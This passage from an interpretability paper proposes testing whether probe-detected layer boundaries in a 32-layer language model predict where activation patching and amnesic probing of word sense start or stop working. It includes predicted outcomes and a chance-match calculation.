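None of these studies uses a boundary found with probes to predict the result of an intervention. Zhang and colleagues came closest when they added noise to one stage at a time, but their detected boundaries did no better than random ones. A sharper test would be to find the boundary on one dataset, predict where an intervention should start or stop working, and check the prediction on another dataset.

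Word sense in a 32-layer decoder makes a convenient example, as long as the clue comes before the ambiguous word, as in "Her savings bank closed":

1. Train probes on the hidden state of "bank" and similar words at every layer, and fit a curve with a jump and a curve without one to held-out sentences. Suppose a jump between layers 11 and 12 predicts the scores best.
2. Predict when replacing the clue will stop working. If one swaps the hidden state of "savings" for that of "river", the model should continue the text as if about a river, but only up to layer 11. From layer 12 on, the sense should already be stored at "bank".
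3. Predict when erasing the sense will start to work. Amnesic probing on the hidden state of "bank" should change the continuation from layer 12 on, and do little before that.
4. Carry out both interventions at every layer on different ambiguous words in differently built sentences. Remove random directions at the same layers as a control, since some layers are more fragile than others.
5. Fit curves with and without a jump to the effects, and compare the result with the predicted layer.

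The three views of boundaries expect different results:

| View | Replacing the clue | Erasing the sense at "bank" |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct stages | Stops working near layer 12 | Starts working near layer 12 |
| Gradual build-up | Loses its effect over many layers | Gains its effect over many layers |
| No location from probes | Any change falls at a layer unrelated to the probes' jump | Same |

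If the two interventions give different results, and replacing "savings" at layer 20 still changes the text, the model is probably drawing on the clue directly, and the sense that probes decode at "bank" is at least partly unused.

A match in one model wouldn't prove much. A 32-layer model has 31 places between neighbouring layers, so a jump at a random place would fall within one step of the prediction about 10% of the time. Matches in three of four models would happen by chance only about 0.3% of the time if the models were independent, but more often if they shared training data. The test would therefore need models from different families. It would also need sentences whose sense a classifier couldn't guess from the words alone.
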